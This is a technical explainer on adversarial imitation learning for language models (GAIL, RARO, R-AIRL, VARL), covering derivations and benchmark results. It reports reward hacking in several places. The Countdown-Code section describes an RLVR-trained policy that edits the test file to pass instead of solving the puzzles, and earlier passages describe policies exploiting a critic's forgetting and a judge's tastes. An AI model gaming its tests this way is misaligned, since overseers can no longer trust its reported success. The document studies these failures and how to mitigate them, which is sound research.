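*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which the expert's behavior would be close to the best possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the search in terms of a cost $c$, which is a reward with the sign flipped. Apart from a term that regularizes the cost, the problem is:

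$$\max_c \left[\min_\pi \Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)] - H(\pi)\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)]\right]$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $a$ an action, $\pi_E$ the expert, and $H$ the entropy. The inner part finds the policy that does best under a given cost, with a bonus for varied choices. The outer part looks for a cost under which the expert compares well even with that policy. Solving this literally requires a full run of reinforcement learning for each cost tried. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call the approach indirect and potentially slow. Their alternative, GAIL, trains the policy and a classifier together.

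The classifier is the *discriminator*. It takes a prompt and an output and returns $D(x,y)$, its estimate of the probability that the expert wrote the output. With $\rho(y\mid x)$ for the expert's distribution over outputs, its training objective is:

$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log D(x,y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big)\right]$$

One output $y$ contributes $\rho\log D + \pi\log(1-D)$ to this total. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $\rho/D = \pi/(1-D)$, and so:

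$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{\rho(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}$$

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) gives the optimal discriminator for an agent's actions, and Damani and colleagues use it for language models. Its score $D$ for an action is the experts' probability of taking that action divided by the sum of the experts' and the policy's probabilities. Suppose experts fix bugs with a small edit 80% of the time and a rewrite 20% of the time, while the policy makes small edits only 10% of the time. A small edit then scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89 and a rewrite scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.18, so a policy that receives $D$ as its reward will shift toward small edits. If it overshoots and makes them 95% of the time, a small edit scores about 0.46 and a rewrite about 0.80, so the reward favors rewrites. When the policy makes small edits 80% of the time,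 as the experts do, both score 0.5 and the reward favors neither.

Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $2\,\text{JS}(\rho,\pi) - \log 4$, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. Ho and Ermon show that a policy trained against the discriminator minimizes this divergence, so in principle it can imitate the expert exactly. They state the result for occupancy measures, which record how often an agent gets into each situation and takes each action there. For a model that answers a single prompt, with the whole answer as one action, the occupancy measure is the distribution over answers.

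The discriminator's score changes as the policy trains. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) cautions that rewards learned this way may not correspond to any true reward, even though they help the policy match the expert. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, because it doesn't recover a reward function. The bug-fixing example shows why, since the best discriminator returns 0.5 for everything once the policy matches the experts.

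### RARO and hidden reasoning

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, designed RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization) for policies that reason before they answer and demonstrations that contain only the answer. Write $a$ for the answer and $z$ for the reasoning before it. SFT would raise the probability of the expert's answer, but that probability is now a sum over all the reasoning that could have led there:

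$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)$$

Nobody can compute this exactly. Even with only two options per token, there are about $10^{30}$ possible traces of 100 tokens, and Cai and colleagues allow traces of up to 2,048 tokens.

They learn a reward $r_\phi$ instead. Under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the best policy for that reward has a closed form, in which $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one:

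$$\pi^*(a\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_\phi(a,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The goal is a reward whose best policy makes the expert's answers as probable as possible. Differentiating the log-likelihood of those answers with respect to the reward's parameters gives:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{expert}}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,x)\right]\Big)$$

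The update raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's answers. Both averages need only sampled answers, regardless of the reasoning that came before them, so the update avoids the impossible sum. It is approximate because it uses the current policy in place of $\pi^*$.

In RARO the reward comes from a *critic*, a discriminator that is itself a language model and reasons in text before giving a verdict. In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer and says whether it came from the expert or the policy. That breaks down as the policy improves. The critic has nothing to compare the answer with, and against a perfect imitator its verdicts are coin flips, which then become the policy's reward. RARO's critic therefore reads the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, without being told which is which, and either picks one or declares a tie.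 In the two mathematical experiments, the rewards were:

| Critic's verdict | Reward for critic | Reward for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

Because the critic receives 0.55 for declaring a tie, it should pick an answer only when it has more than a 55% chance of spotting the expert's. When the two answers are equally good, its chance is 50%, so it does better by declaring a tie, and the policy receives a steady 0.6 rather than 0 or 1 at random. In the poetry experiment, the critic received 0.5 for a tie, the same as it would average by guessing blindly.

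A critic that trains only on recent outputs forgets old ones, and Cai and colleagues found that the policy could exploit this by cycling through a fixed set of tricks. They keep a *replay buffer* of all the policy's past answers and draw half of the critic's training pairs from it. They also use a single language model as both policy and critic, which saves memory and lets one GRPO batch train both. A training step took 15% to 32% longer than with RLVR. On Countdown, one of the two mathematical tasks, RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before its verdicts are useful.

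### How RARO did on puzzles, mathematics and poems

All the policies started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, but the source of the expert demonstrations varied by task. In Countdown, the task is to combine four given integers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the solutions, and Cai and colleagues discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve. For DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, the demonstrations were the dataset's final answers with no reasoning. Only the poetry came from human experts, with about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each poem, and also judged each new poem by comparing it with the original. The figures are percentages.

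| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry win rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| SFT with model-written reasoning | 12.5 | 34.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | n/a |

RARO comes closest to RLVR on Countdown, where checking is much easier than solving. In one transcript from the paper, the critic acts more or less as a verifier: it evaluates both expressions, finds that one equals 24 and the other 87, and picks the one that equals 24. On DeepMath, checking an answer often means solving the problem, and RARO trails RLVR by 8.7 points at 7B. RLVR had the same reference answers but could compare them directly with the policy's, so the gap is roughly the performance lost by replacing that comparison with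 a learned critic.

SFT is a weak baseline on DeepMath because training on bare answers teaches the model to skip its reasoning, and the 7B model ended up slightly worse than it began. On Countdown, SFT's accuracy stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token budget, while RARO's rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. In RARO's transcripts, the policy tries combinations, marks them as too high or too low, and tries others. Accuracy on Countdown fell by about four points for RLVR and five for RARO when model size increased from 1.5B to 3B.

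In poetry, a 25% win rate is more than four times SFT's, but a policy as good as the poets would win about half the time. The win rate rose with model size, from 7.8% at 1.5B to 17.2% at 3B. Training was less stable than in mathematics, with rewards and validation scores fluctuating around a rising trend. Cai and colleagues selected the best checkpoint on validation data for every method, which helps most when scores fluctuate like this.

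The critic can also rank finished answers. Using it to run a knockout tournament among 16 samples from the 7B policy raised DeepMath accuracy from 57.5% to 68.4% but left the poetry win rate at 25.0%. At 3B, the poetry win rate rose from 17.2% to 21.9%, so the critic has some ability to pick better poems, but less than is desirable in the source of the reward. Its written reasoning also raises doubts, since one published transcript includes praise for a poem's use of "an abstractus timeframe-filled poem" as a metaphor.

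To see which parts matter, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath:

| Removed from RARO | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.3 |
| Shared model | 39.4 |
| Tie option | 38.6 |
| Pairwise comparison | 36.9 |
| Critic's reasoning | 35.9 |
| Replay buffer | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of sharing the model could be noise. Removing the buffer or the critic's reasoning hurts more, lowering accuracy to the level of SFT. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to oscillate after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output only ties. Without reasoning, the critic also ended up outputting only ties, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

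Even in the full method, the critic ended up labeling around 70% of pairs as ties. The 1.5B policy solves only about 41% of the test problems. Unless it did far better on the training problems, many of those ties must have been between a right answer and a wrong one, and each tie gave the policy a reward of 0.6.

### Labeling by answer instead of by author

RARO's critic isn't given the reasoning behind the policy's answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a critic on the reasoning itself, which makes style a bigger problem. An expert's reasoning differs from a small model's in vocabulary, layout and length, and a critic can use any of these to tell them apart without assessing whether the reasoning is sound.

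Their method, R-AIRL, changes what the labels mean. The positive examples are the expert's traces plus any policy trace that reaches the same final answer as the expert. The negative examples are policy traces that reach a different answer, plus expert traces with errors planted in them, such as a flipped arithmetic sign or an altered number. Both classes now contain text in both styles, so style alone can't separate them. The critic is a token classifier, and the reward for token $t$ is the log-odds of the positive class:

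$$r_t = \log\frac{D_t}{1-D_t}$$

A $D_t$ of 0.9 gives a reward of about +2.2, 0.5 gives zero, and 0.1 gives −2.2. The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last one.

An ablation with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, which has human-written demonstrations, measures the effect of the labels. The policy solved 31% of the problems with labels based on authorship and 56% with labels based on answer agreement. The correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and planted errors raised it to 0.54. With the full set of corruptions, the correlation between the reward and format fell from 0.28 to 0.11, but accuracy barely rose above 56%.

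Over three datasets and three models of 4B to 8B parameters, the best version of R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine comparisons. Language models wrote the demonstrations for the two datasets other than GSM8K, and doctors checked the quality of the medical ones. The largest gain was with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, from 70.1% to 85.8%, using a reward on only the last token. With a reward on every token, the same model scored 38.4%, because the critic's mistakes on individual tokens made the training signal noisy. These dense rewards are better for locating errors. When Fanconi and colleagues planted a single error in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in a Llama 8B critic's reward came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

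The R-AIRL paper describes its method as free of an external verifier, which is true in a narrow sense, but RLVR also scores grade-school mathematics by checking whether two final answers agree. Using this check directly as the reward scored higher than R-AIRL in all nine comparisons. R-AIRL adds a score for individual steps and a way to rank candidate solutions without a reference answer. The method doesn't extend easily to poems or software patches. Two good patches for the same bug seldom match, and deciding whether they are equivalent requires the kind of verifier that is missing.

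### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the expert's answer

A cheaper route needs no critic. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) presents VeriFree, in which the policy writes only the reasoning. The training program appends the reference answer $a^*$ and computes how probable the policy finds it. That probability, $\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$, is the reward. Its average over the policy's own reasoning is:

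$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\right] = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z) = \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)$$

This is the sum that RARO was built to avoid. It can't be computed exactly, but sampled reasoning gives an unbiased estimate of it. The gradient is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x) + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

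Training reinforces reasoning in proportion to how probable it makes the reference answer, and applies an SFT update to that answer with the same weight. *RLPR* (2025) also uses the probability of the reference answer as a reward. Such methods are attractive, according to *DARL* (2026), because they extend RLVR to general reasoning without a verifier for each domain. Tang and colleagues' related method, JEPO, assumes a known reference answer and rewards the policy for matching it, according to Cai and colleagues.

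Rewards based on the probability of an expert's answer are hard to use when the answer is long. *RLPR* notes that VeriFree only handles answers shorter than seven tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if each token has probability 0.9, a seven-token answer has probability 0.48 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. Taking the logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, and the average log-probability is a lower bound on the log-likelihood that SFT would maximize. But the reward still depends on the probability of one particular answer, and a good plan for a poem leaves most of the words open, so thousands of good poems could follow from it.

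Cai and colleagues tested two rewards of this kind, one based on log-probability and one on perplexity (in effect, the average probability per token), and reported the better of the two. On DeepMath, it ranked second to RARO at every model size. On poetry, it barely helped. GPT-5's average grade out of 100 for the 1.5B model's poems rose from 35.0 to 36.4, compared with 53.7 for SFT and 67.8 for RARO. At 7B, the grade rose from 54.0 to 55.4.

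The implementation may explain some of that failure. The log-probability reward was 0.1 times the log-probability of the answer, with a floor of −1. Any answer with a log-probability below −10 therefore got the same reward, and a 100-token poem falls below that even if every token has probability 0.9. Most poems would have received the minimum reward whatever the reasoning, leaving GRPO with no differences to learn from. The perplexity version has no such floor, so the result is still evidence against likelihood rewards for poetry, but only from one working variant on one family of models.

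### Turning a reference answer into a checklist

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, take reference answers apart before training begins. In their method, RLVRR, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that a good response must address. For each point, it picks out the keywords in the reference that carry it, none longer than two words. These make up about 15% of the text. It also writes small Python functions that check measurable features of style, such as length and Markdown formatting, and gives each function a weight. After that, ordinary code computes the reward, which is the average of a content score and a style score. With $K_m$ for the sequence of keywords that belong to point $m$, the content score over $M$ points is:

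$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}\big(K_m^{\text{ref}},\,K_m^{\text{policy}}\big)}{\max\big(|K_m^{\text{ref}}|,\,|K_m^{\text{policy}}|\big)}$$

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of keywords that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference uses keywords A, B and C, a response with A and C scores 2/3. A response that goes through A, B and C twice scores 3/6, because the repeats make the denominator larger. Counting only which keywords appear would give the repetitive response full marks. When Jiang and colleagues tried that, the policy learned to write very long responses that covered every keyword, and its benchmark average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

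That average covers five instruction-following tests, and the next table shows it for Qwen2.5 base models. The GRPO runs used 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the reference answers.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO, likelihood reward (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| GRPO, preference-trained reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
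| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Jiang and colleagues say that RLVRR substantially outperforms SFT trained on ten times the data. The margins are 0.6 and 1.3 points, so "matches" would be fairer, though matching SFT with a tenth of the examples is a good result. Building the checks cost $21.36 in API calls, and computing the reward added 0.7% to training time, compared with 8.3% for the reward model. GPT-4.1-mini graded one of the five tests, though, and might favor responses modeled on those of the related GPT-4o-mini.

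In the RLPR row, a likelihood reward clearly worked on open-ended responses, since random rewards took the 3B model only to 11.0. This complicates the poetry result, but the likelihood reward beat SFT on the same number of examples by less than a point. These were also base models with no training in following instructions, so they had much more to gain from any decent reference than the instruction-tuned models in the poetry experiment.

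RLVRR also combines easily with a verifier. Jiang and colleagues trained the 3B base model using rule-based answer checks for 5,000 mathematics problems and RLVRR for 5,000 open-ended prompts. The resulting model averaged 51.9% on mathematics, the same as a model trained on 10,000 mathematics problems alone. On the open-ended tests, it averaged 30.7, compared with 22.6 for the mathematics-only model.

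Its checks are still narrow. The average falls to 18.1 without the content score but only to 28.3 without the style score, so performance depends mostly on the keywords. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the content score captures tone implicitly, which seems optimistic for phrases of one or two words. A response gets no credit for an excellent point that isn't in the references. Using three references per prompt covers slightly more good answers, but it raised the average by only 0.4 points.

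### When resembling the expert is the wrong target

All these methods measure quality by closeness to the expert, so the best they aim for is to match the expert. If experts fix a certain kind of bug correctly 70% of the time, so does a perfect imitator. A policy that does better than the expert can lose reward. A brilliant fix that no expert would write has $\rho$ close to zero, so the optimal discriminator gives it a score close to zero. Similarly, RARO's critic gets no reward when it picks the policy's poem over the expert's, even if the policy's poem is better. R-AIRL marks sound reasoning as negative if the expert's answer was wrong.

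RARO's experiments don't test this ceiling. The Countdown solutions and DeepMath answers are meant to be correct, so matching the expert would mean a perfect score, and the model's poems are still far from matching the expert's. The ceiling matters less for a 7B model learning from good poets than for a strong policy learning from ordinary professional work, such as hastily merged patches.

Surface imitation is a more immediate problem. Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator working on raw text can rely on any statistical difference, including verbosity, word choice and formatting. They trained a 7B bug-fixing policy with human fixes as demonstrations and a discriminator's score as the only reward. The policy learned to make small edits, but its accuracy didn't improve, so the discriminator could not replace a verifier here. In story writing, their discriminator-only policy kept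 human-like features but did worse than the other reinforcement learning methods when a judge compared its stories with human ones.

This is consistent with RARO's success on Countdown because the critics had different jobs. A Countdown solution can be checked with arithmetic, and correctness is almost the only difference between the expert's expression and the policy's. Recognizing that a patch is wrong may require tracing a program through its test cases, while the size of the edit is obvious. Damani and colleagues' discriminator was also a classifier that scored one patch at a time, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the human fix alongside it. In RARO's ablations, removing either the reasoning or the comparison lowered performance by around five points. RARO's prompts may also help, since the critic is told to identify which mathematical answer is correct, whereas a plain discriminator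 starts with no instruction to look for correctness. Nobody has yet tried a reasoning, pairwise critic on the bug-fixing data. Since those bugs come with unit tests, Damani and colleagues use the tests to check correctness and the discriminator for the rest.

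## Rewarding outputs that pass the check and resemble expert work

Damani and colleagues call their method VARL, for verifier-gated adversarial reinforcement learning. An output gets a reward only if it passes the verifier, and the size of the reward depends on how closely the output resembles the demonstrations. GAIL and RARO also train a discriminator against the policy, but they have no verifier to check correctness, whereas VARL's discriminator only has to compare outputs that already pass.

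### One training step

The reward for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$r(x,y) = v(x,y)\cdot D\big(\phi(y),x\big)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 otherwise. The *feature map* $\phi$ picks out what the discriminator should compare, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. A training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight outputs for each of 128 prompts.
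2. The verifier accepts or rejects each output.
3. The feature map turns each output into the text that the discriminator will read.
4. The discriminator gives that text a score between 0 and 1.
5. The training program multiplies the two scores.
6. The discriminator trains on demonstrations and passing outputs, and GRPO uses the products to update the policy.

Suppose two patches out of eight pass, one a small edit and the other a rewrite, and the discriminator gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The six failures get 0, so the average reward is 0.125. VARL subtracts this average without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives the small edit an advantage of +0.775, the rewrite −0.025, and each failure −0.125. RLVR would give both passing patches +0.75. Under VARL, the update makes the rewrite slightly less probable even though it passes.

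Unlike RLVR, VARL can learn from a group in which all eight patches pass, because the discriminator may give them different scores. Neither method learns anything when all eight fail.

The discriminator starts from the same kind of language model as the policy, with a classification head added. Its batches contain equal numbers of demonstrations and passing policy outputs. If failed outputs were included, the discriminator could do well by recognizing broken programs, which the verifier already catches.

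Training two models against each other is unstable because every update to one changes the problem for the other. Damani and colleagues take three precautions. They train only the discriminator for the first 20 steps. After that, half of the policy outputs used to train the discriminator are recent, and half come from a replay buffer of earlier passing outputs, much like RARO's. They also skip the discriminator's update whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is 80% or higher, because a discriminator that is nearly always right would give almost every policy output a score near zero, leaving few score differences for GRPO to learn from. They say these precautions reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

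### The feature map

For story writing, the discriminator compares descriptions of human stories with descriptions of the policy's stories, not the stories themselves. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, writes each description, with at most three sentences under each of five headings: plot and structure, characterization, coherence, style, and engagement and originality.

Damani and colleagues also tried giving the discriminator the raw stories. It relied heavily on their length, the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training, and the verifier's reward ended up lower. If human stories tend to be longer than the policy's, the discriminator can identify most of them by length alone, so longer stories get more reward and the policy writes longer ones. Once the policy's stories are longer than the human ones, the discriminator has to learn the opposite rule, which probably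 explains the swings. A description of limited size removes most of the difference in length, so the discriminator has to rely on plot, character and tone.

One drawback of the descriptions is that they contain opinions. Gemini is prompted to assess emotional impact and originality, so the discriminator partly compares Gemini's literary judgments. The feature map also determines which parts of expert work count. If a map for bug fixing kept only the number of changed lines, training would not reward the policy for naming its variables the way people do.

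### Pass rate times affinity

The expected reward splits into two factors, one for correctness and one for resemblance. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the policy's output passes, and let $z=\phi(y)$ be the features of an output. Write $\pi^+(z\mid x)$ for the distribution of features among the policy's *passing* outputs and $\rho(z\mid x)$ for their distribution among the demonstrations. Failing outputs earn nothing, so:

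$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \alpha\,\sum_z \pi^+(z\mid x)\,D(z,x)$$

The discriminator trains only on demonstrations and passing outputs. By the argument in the previous section, the best possible one is $D^* = \rho/(\rho+\pi^+)$. Substituting it gives:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\right] = \alpha\cdot A, \qquad A = \sum_z \frac{\rho(z\mid x)\,\pi^+(z\mid x)}{\rho(z\mid x)+\pi^+(z\mid x)}$$

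The second factor, $A$, is the *affinity* between the policy's passing outputs and the demonstrations. It is 0 when they have no features in common and 0.5 when their distributions are identical. It can also be written in terms of a distance between the two distributions, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence $\Delta$, which runs from 0 to 2:

$$A = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \sum_z \frac{(\rho-\pi^+)^2}{\rho+\pi^+}$$

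Suppose humans make small edits 90% of the time and rewrite the program 10% of the time, while the policy's passing patches have the opposite proportions. The affinity is then:

$$A = \frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9+0.1} + \frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1+0.9} = 0.18$$

If this policy passes 65% of the time, its expected reward is 0.65 × 0.18 ≈ 0.12. A policy that passes only 50% of the time but edits exactly as humans do gets 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25, more than twice as much, and it would still get slightly more with a pass rate of 24%. A policy can therefore give up a great deal of correctness for resemblance and still increase its average reward. Damani and colleagues say that the gate makes correctness the primary objective, which is true of any single output, since a failure always scores lowest, but not of the average. A policy that passed 65% of the time and edited as humans do would get the most, 0.65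 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33.

The affinity must cover only passing outputs. The paper's proof sums over all of the policy's outputs, which is correct only if an output's features are independent of whether it passes. Suppose half of the policy's patches are small edits, which all fail, and half are rewrites, which all pass. Experts make small edits 90% of the time and rewrites 10% of the time. Summing over all outputs gives an expected reward of about 0.20, because the sum includes the failed small edits. The correct value is about 0.045, because every passing patch is a rewrite and the best discriminator gives rewrites 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09. The algorithm is unaffected because it already filters the discriminator's training data.

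### Using the probability itself as the reward

VARL could transform the discriminator's score before multiplying. Damani and colleagues compare four functions $g(D)$, each corresponding to a different measure of distance from the demonstrations. The table shows the reward each would give a passing output.

| $g(D)$ | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ | $D=0.99$ | Distance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
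| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 | Reverse KL |
| $\log\big(1+\frac{D}{1-D}\big)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | One-sided Jensen-Shannon |
| $\sqrt{\frac{D}{1-D}}$ | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 9.95 | Squared Hellinger |
| $D$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | Vincze–Le Cam |

The first row is the log-odds reward that R-AIRL uses. It doesn't work with a gate, because a failing patch gets 0 and a working rewrite gets −2.20, so the policy does better by failing. The affinity has the same problem, because it becomes the negative of a KL divergence and so is never above zero. In the example with reversed proportions, the affinity is −1.76, which makes the expected reward −1.14 at a pass rate of 65% and −0.88 at 50%. Breaking more programs would therefore increase the expected reward.

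The second and third functions are never negative, but they have no upper limit. One output with a score of 0.99 can receive several times the reward of a good ordinary one, which makes the policy's updates noisy. Only $g(D)=D$ is both positive and bounded, so VARL uses the probability directly. This weakens the pressure toward variety. If humans often do something that the policy almost never does, the square root would reward a rare success at it very strongly, while $D$ can't go above 1.

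### Bug fixing

In the bug-fixing experiment, VARL raised the pass rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from about 50% to about 65%, level with RLVR, and kept its edits close in size to the human ones. The 500 test programs come from problems that don't appear in the training data. VARL's patch fixes the `.sort()` program described earlier by moving the call to its own line and replacing `^` with `**`, and it leaves the rest of the logic alone. The reasoning that the policy wrote before the patch is vaguer and mentions only a possible "issue with sorting or the logic."

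The human fixes come from *RunBugRun* (Prenner and Robbes, 2023), a dataset built from programming competition submissions. Prenner and Robbes warn that most of its programs are short algorithms, very different from large software projects. Competitors want their submissions accepted and don't have to worry about whether a colleague can review or maintain the code, and the discriminator can only teach the model habits that appear in this data.

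A simpler way to get small edits is to measure them. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO by penalizing large edits. The penalty applies only to correct patches, and only when enough of the group is correct. It depends on how a patch's size compares with that of the other correct patches in the group, so the reward needs no human fix. The paper tests the method on planted bugs in Python and in Verilog, a hardware design language. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent. "Small fix" means that the patch passes and changes no more than the reference fix.

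| Training | Python, passes | Python, small fix | Verilog, passes | Verilog, small fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 60.7 | 57.4 | 36.7 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 89.8 | 47.4 | 68.4 | 8.5 |
| GRPO with edit penalty | 91.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 68.1 |

Training on correctness alone made small fixes rarer in both languages, which independently confirms the problem that VARL addresses. The results also show that a formula can solve much of that problem without demonstrations.

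The penalty isn't always free. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, tried it on Qwen3.5-9B with programs that contain a single faulty line. The average edit shrank from 11.9 lines to 3.5, compared with correctness-only GRPO, but the pass rate fell from 63.9% to 59.3%. Their own method checks whether each edit was needed. It swaps the model's change into the reference repair, reruns the tests, and gives credit for the lines that the fix depends on. That brought the average down to 3.0 lines with a pass rate of 62.5%. (Correctness-only GRPO did not enlarge the average edit on these held-out bugs, where the untrained model already changed 13.7 lines. What fell was the proportion of edited lines that were necessary.)

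Prompting can also reduce unnecessary edits. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) found that even strong models such as GPT-5.5 change more code than a bug requires, and that telling models to preserve the original code cut the average excess by about a third. VARL's bug-fixing prompt already told every model not to rewrite from scratch, so VARL outperformed RLVR even though both had a similar instruction.

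Damani and colleagues did not compare VARL with an edit penalty, so their experiment shows that demonstrations can teach a policy to make small edits, but not that demonstrations are necessary. A penalty favors the smallest working edit, whereas the discriminator favors edits of the size people make, including the larger ones that some bugs need. The stronger argument for a discriminator is that it can pick up habits nobody has thought to write a formula for, and measuring edit size in bug fixes doesn't test that.

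### Stories

Damani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write stories from 25,000 Reddit prompts, each paired with a highly rated human story. Nobody has a formula for scoring stories, so the "verifier" was a Gemini model that read two stories for the same prompt and picked the better one. This is a judge rather than a check in the usual sense, and a policy can learn to exploit it. For evaluation, they used a different judge, GPT-5.5, to compare the policy's stories with human ones on 200 held-out prompts.

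VARL raised the win rate against human stories from about 2% to about 22%. RLVR scored slightly higher, but with 200 prompts a win rate of 22% has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. SFT lowered the win rate, and training on the discriminator alone barely changed it.

RLVR won with a narrow range of stories. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. The Gemini judge may favor such prose or just not penalize it. Either way, once a style starts winning, GRPO makes it more frequent, and the reward doesn't depend on how similar the stories are to each other.

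With VARL, a style earns less reward as the policy uses it more often. Suppose tone is the only feature, and half of the policy's winning stories are ominous, compared with 10% of the human ones. The best discriminator then gives an ominous story a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17 and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64, so an ominous winner earns about a quarter as much reward as another winner.

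The published samples for one prompt, about humans who build their own portal to the realm of elves and dwarves, show the difference. The SFT story is a string of pleasant encounters in which the hero's heart swells with joy three times. The RLVR story has gates a thousand meters high, a sky that turns yellow and then black, and a narrator who knows the world is doomed. It ends with a series of one-line paragraphs. The VARL story is about a farmer who drinks too much and sets out to find his missing brother. It has a plot and an ending, but it is muddled about whether the brother left his belongings behind.

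Damani and colleagues also report that VARL's stories were more varied than RLVR's and closer to the human ones overall. They measured this with 15 labels per story, such as genre, tone, pacing and type of ending. Several of the labels, including tone, plot structure, originality and coherence, are also topics in the descriptions that VARL's discriminator trained on, which gave VARL an advantage on this measure. The win rate is fairer evidence because neither the training judge nor the discriminator played any part in GPT-5.5's verdicts.

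### Countdown-Code

In the third experiment, a policy can cheat its verifier by editing the test file. The task is the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 15,000 puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini, rather than human experts, wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them are hacks. All the methods started from a model already trained with SFT on this data. The discriminator's feature map keeps the two returned files and drops the reasoning.

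The model trained with RLVR quickly stopped doing arithmetic and edited the test instead. VARL raised true accuracy from about 20% to about 60%, close to that of a model trained directly on the gold reward, and about 1% of the VARL model's outputs were hacks. SFT and discriminator-only training led to little hacking but improved accuracy little. In a published transcript, the VARL model tries a dozen combinations of 2, 29 and 54 before it finds that 54/2 + 29 makes 56.

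VARL's policy began to cheat around step 30 and then stopped. Damani and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the formula. Hacks made up 10% of the demonstrations, as ominous stories did in the previous example. Once half of the policy's passing outputs are hacks, the best discriminator therefore gives a hack a score of 0.17 and an honest solution 0.64.

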